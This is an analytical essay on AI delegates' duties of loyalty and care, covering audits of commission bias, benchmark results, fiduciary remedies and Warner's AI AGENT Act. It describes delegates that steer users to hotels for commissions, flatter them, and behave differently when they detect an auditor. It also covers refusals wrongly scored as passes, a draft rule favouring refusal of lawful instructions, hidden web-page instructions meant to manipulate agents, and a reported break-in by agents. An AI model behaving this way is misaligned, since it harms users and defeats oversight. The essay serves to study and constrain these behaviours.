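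Another scenario called for the model to disclose a commission on project-management software. The model refused to help, and the conflict check couldn't run because the scenario lacked the necessary data. An earlier version of Greenwood's software counted this as a pass, which he corrected. The perfect score for asking users to confirm purchases has a similar weakness, because refusals also counted as passes.

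*Faithful Delegates?* (Dylan Liu, 2026) presents a much larger test, with 1,764 scenarios in which a delegate negotiates over matters such as refunds, hospital bills and second-hand sales. To succeed, the delegate must reach a deal within the user's limits if one exists and walk away if none does. It must also get her approval where she requires it and keep her secrets. A program checks the log of each negotiation, so the main score doesn't depend on grading by another model.

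The 17 models Liu tested succeeded in between 6% and 75% of scenarios, and 48% of the deals they made broke at least one duty. A simple rule-following program succeeded in 92%, which shows that the task was feasible. That program captured 70% of the gain available to the user, but it captured none when Liu added one sentence revealing the lowest offer the user would accept, because the other side then offered exactly that amount. Real opponents don't always exploit such a disclosure so quickly. Liu also ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

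A company that counted only completed deals would rank the models in much the same order but wouldn't learn which deals were improper. Nobody pays the delegate in these negotiations, so the results can't show whether a commission would sway it.

### Three hotels and a commission

Suppose a user is choosing between three hotels. After she pays the bill, hotel A is worth $80 to her, B $76 and C $60. The hotels pay the deployer commissions of $0, $15 and $40 respectively. The delegate scores each hotel as its value to the user plus w times the commission, where w is the weight it gives to the deployer's revenue, and recommends the hotel with the highest score.

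| Hotel | Value to the user | Commission | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | **80** | 80 | 80 |
| B | 76 | 15 | 76 | **80.5** | 86.5 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 60 | 72 | **88** |

A loyal delegate gives the commission no weight (w = 0) and picks A. Once w passes 4/15 (about 0.27), the delegate picks B, because the weighted commission then exceeds the $4 the user loses. Once w passes 0.64, it picks C. A delegate with w = 0.7 therefore picks C, which costs the user $20 and earns the deployer $40.

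An auditor can expose this with the comparison used for the hearing-aid assistant. She sets all three commissions to zero, changes nothing else and runs the request again. If the recommendation changes from B or C to A, the commissions caused the original choice. The same test would check whether a deployer has neutralised a conflict in Lange's sense. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes a 2025 workshop at Stanford where participants proposed independent audits and simulations for this purpose.

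An unchanged choice in one test is weak evidence that the delegate is unbiased. At w = 0.2 the delegate is biased, but hotel B scores only 79, so the delegate still picks A. The auditor can find the bias by raising B's commission until the choice flips, which happens just above $20. Dividing the $4 gap between the hotels by that $20 then gives the auditor w, which is 0.2.

A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so she also needs many runs. Suppose the delegate recommends B in 58% of runs with commissions and 52% of runs without them. Chance could easily produce a gap that large with 100 runs of each kind, but would rarely do so with 1,000.

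The test must also cover the whole service. If other software removes hotel A from the shortlist because it pays no commission, the model cannot recommend it. If the company trained the model to prefer its partners by name, setting the commission to zero will not change the model's recommendations. The auditor would also have to swap the hotels' names and see whether the recommendation follows the name or the hotel.

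*TourMart* (Yao Liu, 2026) describes a related test for travel sites. A simulated traveller considers the same package twice, once with a sales message from a model that knows about the commission and once with a plain factual description. In 143 close cases, the sales message raised acceptances by 7.7 percentage points, or 11 extra bookings. Liu chose cases where a small push could change the decision, so the increase among ordinary customers would probably be smaller. The comparison also mixes the effect of the commission with the effect of writing style, since a lively message may sell more than a dry one even when nobody earns a commission. Having the same model write a new message with the commission set to zero would separate the two effects.

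### When the value estimates are wrong

Now suppose the deployer removes commissions from the delegate's scoring, so w really is zero. The delegate still has to estimate each hotel's value to the user, which it learns from ratings that guests give at check-in. Hotel C has a splendid lobby and free drinks. Hotel A is plain, but its guests sleep well. Based on the ratings, the delegate values A at 74, B at 75 and C at 82, so it recommends C, which is actually worth 60.

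The auditor sets the commissions to zero and reruns the request. The delegate recommends C again, so it passes the test, although the user has lost $20.

We can write the delegate's score as v + b + wc, where v is the hotel's true value to the user, b is the error in the estimate, c is the commission and w is its weight. Setting c to zero removes only wc, so the error is the same in both runs and comparing them can't reveal it. The deployer may profit from the error, since it still collects $40 from hotel C.

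The same thing happens with flattery. If an assistant has learned from ratings to praise the widow's investment in her husband's old company, there is no commission to remove. An auditor could rerun the conversation a thousand times and get the same praise every time.

To catch this error, the auditor needs evidence about the user's interests that doesn't come from the ratings. After a guest has stayed at hotel C, the auditor should show them hotels A and C with their prices and ask which they would book if they were making the trip again. Asking only whether they regret their choice could miss the error, because a guest who has never heard of hotel A may be content with hotel C.

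Asking users later can still miss a problem. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) discusses two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people choosing e-books. Yao Liu reports that 61.2% of people picked a randomly sponsored title when an AI system actively promoted them, compared with 22.4% using ordinary search. But when participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The sponsored books may have been about as good as the others, in which case the biased recommendations didn't leave users worse off. Or a one-dollar choice may be too crude to detect a modest loss, and users who expressed no regret may still have missed something better.

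Outcomes are stronger evidence when someone can measure them. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) recommends that financial firms monitor outcomes and log the reasons for each piece of advice. For hotels, a deployer could count complaints, early departures and repeat bookings. But guests who choose C may differ from those who choose A, much as very satisfied patients may differ from dissatisfied ones. To account for this, the deployer could randomly assign consenting users to A or C and compare their stays, but this would be fair only while it didn't know which hotel was better.

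Independent review can find problems sooner. A reviewer reads what the user asked for and ranks the hotels without seeing the ratings, the commissions or the delegate's choice. If reviewers keep ranking hotel A first when the delegate picked C, the delegate's value estimates are suspect. At twelve minutes a case, reviewing 500 recommendations would take 100 hours. If 10% of all recommendations were poor, a random sample of 500 would estimate that percentage to within about three points.

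Using another language model as the reviewer would be cheaper but riskier. Maier and colleagues cite research in which the best model judge scored 0.65 to 0.70 for agreement with human raters on factual questions but below 0.20 on more interpretive ones. A model could reliably check whether a reply mentioned the price, but people should judge whether the hotel suited the user, at least until someone shows that the model agrees with them. A model trained on similar ratings might also share the delegate's bias toward hotel C.

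The outcome of pension advice could take decades to emerge. Instead of waiting, a reviewer can judge the advice as a court would under the duty of care, on the facts available when it was given.

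## Enforcing the duties on AI delegates

Suppose an auditor reruns a travel company's bookings and finds that its AI delegate often chose hotels for their commissions. Most guests lost a few dollars and didn't notice. If courts could compensate only guests who came forward and proved a loss, the company would keep nearly everything it made. Fiduciary law therefore has remedies based on what the wrongdoer gained.

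### Remedies for a breach nobody noticed

A court that orders disgorgement makes the fiduciary hand over his profit, as Boardman had to, whether or not the principal lost anything. A hotel guest would have to show that the company owed her loyalty and took a commission on her booking, which appears in the company's accounts. She would not have to show which hotel an honest delegate would have picked, as she would if she had to prove a loss.

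A court can also declare a constructive trust, which treats particular property as the principal's from the moment the fiduciary received it. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital* (2014), Cedar negotiated for investors who bought a Monte Carlo hotel for €211.5 million, while the seller paid Cedar €10 million for arranging the sale. The UK Supreme Court ruled that Cedar held the €10 million on trust for the investors. Under such a trust, the principal can claim any gains from investing the money and, if the fiduciary goes bankrupt, takes the money ahead of his ordinary creditors. That could matter to the customers of a start-up that collapses after someone exposes its commissions, although they would have to trace the commissions to an account or asset that still exists.

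Rescission undoes the transaction. The woman who bought the $2,200 hearing aids would return them and get her money back. English courts let a principal undo a contract with someone who secretly paid her agent, and the maker secretly paid the company behind her delegate. This ground for rescission applies even if the hearing aids work and she paid the advertised price. Rescission is less useful for hotels, since a guest can't return a stay that has already happened.

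The burden of proof also shifts. A claimant normally has to prove every part of her case, but once a principal shows that her fiduciary had a conflict of interest, the fiduciary generally has to prove that he disclosed it and that she consented. Where the law accepts a fair deal as a defence, he also has to prove that the deal was fair. This makes sense for AI delegates because the deployer holds the logs, the ranking settings and the contracts with hotels. A deployer that kept no records would struggle to meet this burden, so it has a reason to keep good ones.

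### Why giving back the gain doesn't deter

Sitkoff's account of fiduciary law relies on deterrence, but disgorgement deters poorly when most breaches stay hidden. Suppose a deployer makes $40 million by favouring hotels that pay it, gaining $4 on each of 10 million bookings. If it has a 5% chance of being caught and a court then takes the whole gain, it will on average pay $2 million and keep $38 million. If the court let it keep 25% of the gain as an allowance, as in *Rukhadze*, the expected payment would fall to $1.5 million.

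More generally, a breach with gain g is profitable on average whenever g is greater than pF, where p is the chance of detection and F is the total the company pays if caught. Deterrence therefore requires F to be at least g/p. For a gain of $40 million, that is $800 million (20 times the gain) if the chance of detection is 5%, $160 million if it is 25%, and $80 million if it is 50%.

The calculation leaves out deterrents other than the fine. Managers may fear a scandal more, and customers may leave. It also assumes that investigators can trace the whole gain and that the company can pay. If investigators can trace only half of the bookings, the multiple of the traced gain has to double. A company worth $300 million can't pay $800 million, so a fine can be large enough to deter it only if the chance of detection is at least 40/300, or about 13%.

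American courts can add punitive damages, but in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the U.S. Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If the users had lost $40 million, compensation plus punitive damages of nine times that amount would total $400 million, half of what the calculation requires.

Private lawsuits may never get that far. Few people would sue over $4 on their own, so users would have to sue as a group, and terms of service often forbid this. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that a phone company had charged them $30.22 in tax on a phone it had advertised as free. The U.S. Supreme Court let the company enforce a clause that required them to arbitrate individually. These obstacles make a good case for a public authority that can count every affected user and impose a penalty larger than the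 gain.

### Raising the chance of detection

Catching more breaches is cheaper than imposing enormous fines on the few that come to light. The obvious first step is to log which hotels the delegate considered, which ones other software had already removed, what each hotel paid, and which model version made the choice. An investigator could then look for a pattern across all 10 million bookings.

But the deployer writes the log. Storing a copy with an outsider can prove that nobody altered the log later, but not that it was complete to begin with. A log also can't show why the model ranked one hotel above another, even if it includes the model's own explanation.

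Rerunning a booking without the commission can show whether the payment affected the delegate's choice, but only if someone has kept the old model and that day's prices. If the developer has retired the model, testing its successor will tell investigators little about the original booking. Reruns also don't detect flattery or a preference for partners that the developer trained into the model.

Outside audits can pick up even rare bias with a modest sample. If commissions change 1% of recommendations, an auditor who reruns 300 random bookings has about a 95% chance of including at least one changed recommendation, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. Getting a representative sample is harder, because a deployer could switch off its bias for anything that looked like an auditor. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, which American regulators disclosed in 2015 had been programmed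 to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Auditors should therefore also book hotels through ordinary accounts, much as researchers sent trained customers to financial advisers in Boston.

If a yearly audit has a 20% chance of exposing the bias, the chance rises to 67% over five years, and the payment needed to deter a total gain of $40 million falls to about $60 million. This assumes that each audit's chance of success is independent of the others. Auditors who use a method that can't detect trained preferences will miss them every year.

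### What the AI AGENT Act would do

The most developed American attempt to enforce such duties is S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on 21 July 2026 as its only sponsor, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as still pending there. On 1 October, an objection was reported to have blocked an AI safety bill from Warner, which is a bad sign for his whole AI package (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

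The bill is mainly about competition. An online platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to let people's AI agents use it on the same terms as the people themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* compares this requirement to the Carterfone decision of 1968, which forced telephone monopolies to let customers connect their own devices. In exchange for access, companies that offer agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and accept duties to their users. This exchange resembles Balkin's tougher bargain with the platforms. The bill also answers part of Khan and Pozen's structural objection, because someone who distrusts her delegate could switch to another without losing access to the platforms.

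Warner first published a discussion draft, which DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) dates to 29 June. The clauses quoted below come from that draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The introduced bill is also 25 pages long, and Davis Wright Tremaine's account of it lists the same duties, ban on waivers, presumption for certified companies and per-user penalties. Any changes therefore seem to be in details of wording, though these can matter in a statute like this one.

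*A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), published with the introduced bill, promises "a duty of loyalty" and agents that behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". But the duties in the June draft are mostly a list of things an agent may not do, and they include neither phrase and no general duty to serve the user's best interest.

### Self-benefit, and whose benefit counts

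The draft prohibits a "custodial user agent", its term for the AI delegate, from managing the user's affairs in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". This would prohibit a delegate from booking a $190 hotel to earn a commission when a better one cost $140.

The bill wouldn't cover a commission on the best hotel, because the user has suffered no detriment. That makes it much less strict than *Boardman*. It is also weak against the deployer with 10 million bookings. If the delegate favoured hotels that paid commission only when two were equally good, no single guest could show a detriment, and the deployer could keep its $40 million.

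The draft defines the agent as software and defines its provider separately, as the company that operates or offers it. Read literally, the clause forbids benefits to the software, which can't benefit from a commission. A provider's lawyer could argue that Congress used two terms because it meant two different things.

That reading would probably fail. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe the rule as covering the company that runs the agent, and other parts of Warner's material support that description. The draft lets "a custodial user agent" file complaints with the FTC, which only a person or company could sensibly do. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a guide to the draft, suggests that affiliate links may be acceptable if an agent "has not subordinated a consumer's interests to its own". Such links pay the company, so the remark makes little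 sense unless the agent's interests include the company's. Still, Congress could avoid the argument by adding "or its provider, or any affiliate of either".

The clauses on harm and expectations also reduce the damage. Overpaying by $50 a night is a foreseeable harm regardless of who receives the commission, and a user can reasonably expect her delegate not to sell its recommendations.

### When the user orders something harmful

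The draft bans acts that will cause the user "any reasonably foreseeable harm". It also bans acts inconsistent with her directions or reasonable expectations. The two rules conflict when she directs the delegate to do something that will harm her.

Suppose the woman who wants to lend her $300,000 to her brother-in-law's brewery uses a bank large enough for the Act to apply. If the delegate sends the money, it causes a harm anyone could foresee. If it refuses, it disobeys her. The draft has no rule for choosing between them, but its wording favours refusal. Both rules limit how an agent may "access or manage" her accounts, and a delegate that does nothing arguably isn't managing them at all, so a cautious provider would have its delegate decline.

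She couldn't solve this by accepting the risk, because the draft doesn't let "any form of user consent" override the duties. Under the draft, a delegate that warned her and then followed her instructions, as a good adviser may, could be breaking federal law.

A court might avoid this result by holding that a risk she knowingly chose doesn't count as a "harm", or that an unexplained refusal falls short of the duty of care. A better solution would be a written exception for lawful instructions that the user confirms after a plain warning. The exception shouldn't cover transactions that profit the provider, since a company could otherwise excuse its own conflicts of interest by getting users to confirm them.

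The duties protect only the user, so they don't clearly forbid a delegate from obeying a user who tells it to claim refunds for goods that did arrive. A platform may cut off an agent that "repeatedly" facilitates fraud, and the ordinary law of fraud still applies to the user. The draft also sets up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and honest mistakes. But it contains nothing like the rule that bars lawyers from helping with fraud.

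### Care, records and the user's data

The agent must act with the care, skill and diligence of "an ordinarily prudent person" in a similar position. This could be a low standard for a delegate that manages investments. A court could raise it by deciding that a delegate advertised as a pension adviser is in the position of an adviser. The draft would be clearer if it required the skill that the provider claims for its product.

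The agent must also keep real-time records of what it does for the user and show them to her on request. This would help the client whose delegate read a request to withdraw $5,000 as an order to cash in her pension. It would help the hotel guest less, because the duty covers "actions taken on the user's behalf", so the record need not include the hotel that her delegate never showed her or the commission on the one it booked. The duty also excludes records that the user has told the agent to delete. Privacy is a good reason for that exception, but a provider could use a prominent delete button to encourage users to erase evidence against it. Keeping a sealed copy for auditors, with the user's name removed, would protect both her privacy and the evidence reasonably well.

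The data clause is the strictest part of the draft. An agent may use what it learns about the user only as reasonably necessary for the service, and never for advertising, profiling or sale. A delegate bound by this rule couldn't sell the casino the date of the gambler's payday. Genasci Smith and colleagues would allow uses beyond the user's instructions with her informed consent, but the draft doesn't. Warner's guide leaves room for contextual advertising, which depends on the subject at hand rather than on tracking the person. With an AI delegate, the two are hard to separate because the subject at hand may itself be personal, such as the user's hearing test.

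Under another clause of the draft, an agent may pass on its authority only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and whoever receives that authority must owe her the same duties. If the start-up that sells the hearing-aid assistant runs it on a laboratory's servers, one could argue that it has passed authority to a system "operated by another entity". The laboratory would then owe the woman the duties directly, which would create the link between them that is missing when the duty depends on an undertaking. The start-up would answer that it merely rents a tool, and the draft doesn't settle which reading is right.

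### A ban on waivers

A provider couldn't escape these duties through its terms of service. When a court decides what a user could reasonably expect, it must ignore any term inconsistent with the duties. A start-up that advertises "a hearing expert on your side" could therefore no longer disclaim that promise in the fine print. The draft is stricter here than the rules for American investment advisers, whose clients can consent to many conflicts of interest.

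A strong ban on waivers can block arrangements that users might sensibly accept. For example, the draft wouldn't let a user accept a delegate that is free because it sometimes books a hotel that costs $2 more and pays a commission. Supporters of the contract view would call this paternalistic. The best reply is that almost nobody would knowingly choose such an arrangement, since so few people open a licence agreement. A narrower ban could let a user approve a particular payment if she saw it beside the best alternative, and this would lose little protection.

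### Certification and the FTC

A provider may be able to register by attesting to its own compliance, and the FTC or a certification body would evaluate the registration within 180 days. Independent bodies could publish standards and assess agents periodically. Certification creates a presumption that the provider has complied, which the FTC can rebut with evidence.

This partly reverses the burden of proof that makes fiduciary law effective against hidden breaches. A conflicted trustee has to justify his conduct, whereas the FTC would have to build a case against a certified provider. That might be fair if certification involved rerunning the delegate's tasks with the commissions removed and making test purchases through ordinary accounts, but not if the certifier mostly read policy documents. The draft bars any certifier that gets most of its revenue from one provider or platform, but a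 certifier that got a fifth of its income from each of five providers would still have reason to keep them happy.

The June draft leaves enforcement to the FTC, which could remove a provider from the register, treat a breach as a violation of one of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, and seek civil penalties. Users can file complaints but have no express right to sue under the draft. Because the draft overrides state law only where the two are inconsistent, users could probably still claim that a provider was a fiduciary at common law.

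The available penalties look large enough to reach the $800 million needed for deterrence. Under the draft, the FTC must count each affected user as a separate violation. If the 10 million bookings came from 10 million users, $800 million would be only $80 a user, and the maximum penalty under the FTC Act was $53,088 per violation in 2025. A court has to consider the company's ability to pay, but it could set the penalty far below the maximum and still reach $800 million.

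FTC enforcement is weaker on penalties and refunds. Under the FTC Act, a company owes civil penalties for breaking a rule only if it knew, or plainly should have known, that the rule prohibited its conduct. A provider could say it didn't know that its model had picked up a preference in training. The FTC could also seek refunds, but that power is meant to redress consumers' injuries, so it is poorly suited to taking away a secret profit that caused no one a loss.

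The draft is also unclear about single breaches. One clause attributes an agent's violations to its provider when they form "a pattern or practice", while another has the FTC set up procedures to deregister any provider whose agent has violated the duties. If a delegate cashes in one pension by mistake, its provider might be deregistered or face no consequences, depending on which clause a court gives more weight.

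Relying on one public enforcer is also risky because its priorities can change. The Labor Department stopped defending its rule on retirement advice after a change of administration, and the FTC could similarly neglect the duties on AI delegates. Giving users a right to sue would reduce that risk somewhat, at least where a single user loses enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

### Who pays for a mistake

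Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the bill doesn't allocate losses when an agent exceeds its authority. Their example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs far more than she expected. The extra cost could fall on the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider, and existing rules on unauthorised payments don't fit well, because she did authorise the agent. The bill also doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind a user to a contract. The working group on fraud and mistakes is instructed to consider losses to businesses and the government, but not losses to users.

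The firm also notes that the bill expects agents to enter platforms through a separate interface and doesn't address agents that take over the user's browser. If a provider can enter a shop that way without registering, it has much less reason to accept the duties. The bill also defines a custodial user agent as software that the user has authorised in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner", so a provider might claim that its opaque, undocumented agent falls outside the Act. Someone who runs an agent on her own computer for herself counts as a provider, so she would owe the duties to herself and have to register with the FTC before using the interface.

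Compulsory access could also make platforms easier to attack. Warner introduced the bill on the day that OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The draft lets platforms deny access on security grounds, but it gives the provider a chance to fix the fault and appeal to the FTC. Sellers could also try to manipulate agents by hiding instructions in their web pages. Describing a hotel favourably is ordinary advertising, even if only an agent reads the page, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the line between manipulation and persuasion to be hard to draw.

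### Product liability and professional advice

State legislators have considered approaches that don't depend on loyalty. New Jersey's Assembly Bill 5607 uses product liability, under which a maker or seller pays for injuries caused by a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. The injured person doesn't have to show that anyone undertook to act for her, and she can usually sue a manufacturer without having a contract with it. This makes it easier to hold the laboratory that trained a model liable. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide to go ahead against the company behind a companion chatbot.

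Fiduciary law is hard to apply to an assistant that flatters people without earning a commission. Product liability law fits this case better. A claimant arguing that the assistant's design was defective would try to show that a safer design was feasible, and could cite OpenAI's figures on GPT-5.

Product liability mostly covers injury to people and damage to property. New Jersey's Product Liability Act defines harm in roughly those terms, though it also includes emotional harm. The loss from overpaying $50 for a hotel or from a badly chosen pension fund doesn't qualify. A delegate that favours hotels that pay for preference may also be working as its maker designed it, without putting anyone in danger. Unless legislators widen the kinds of loss that count, product liability would miss most of a delegate's likely breaches of loyalty.

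New York bill S7263, as introduced in 2025, would forbid companies that operate chatbots from letting them give advice that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it, in professions such as medicine and law. Users could sue for their actual losses, and a company could not escape liability by telling them that the chatbot isn't human. The bill would hold the deployer responsible but not developers who only license their technology to others, whereas product liability can reach those developers too.

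S7263 wouldn't hold a chatbot to a professional's standard of care. Because a chatbot can't get a medical licence, even careful medical advice would breach the rule, although only careless advice is likely to cause losses. Deployers would probably respond by refusing medical and legal questions, which wouldn't help people who can't afford a professional. A rule that allowed answers but held them to the level of skill the deployer had advertised would be closer to how the law treats a bookkeeper who calls himself a pensions expert.

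| What happens | Common-law fiduciary duty | AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Product liability | New York's S7263 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delegate books a worse, dearer hotel for a commission | Breach, if the deployer undertook to act for the user | Breach, if the booking goes through a large platform | Usually no claim for lost money alone | No claim, since booking hotels isn't a licensed profession |
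| The deployer secretly earns a commission on the best hotel | Disgorgement under the English rule | Probably allowed | No claim | No claim |
| An assistant recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine | Possible breach of the duty of care | Probably not covered, because the assistant only gives advice | Claim if a defect caused the injury | Claim for actual losses |
| An assistant praises a reckless investment to keep a subscriber | Possible breach of care or loyalty, but hard to prove | Not covered unless it also manages her account | Usually no claim for lost money alone | Probably no claim |

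These routes can coexist, and the last two would help a user injured by medical advice. Neither would take the $40 million from the deployer that broke near-ties in its own favour, and the AI AGENT Act might not either. Congress could change that by making providers give up any undisclosed payment connected with a user's transaction, whether or not the user lost by it, and by setting the penalty as a multiple of the payments.
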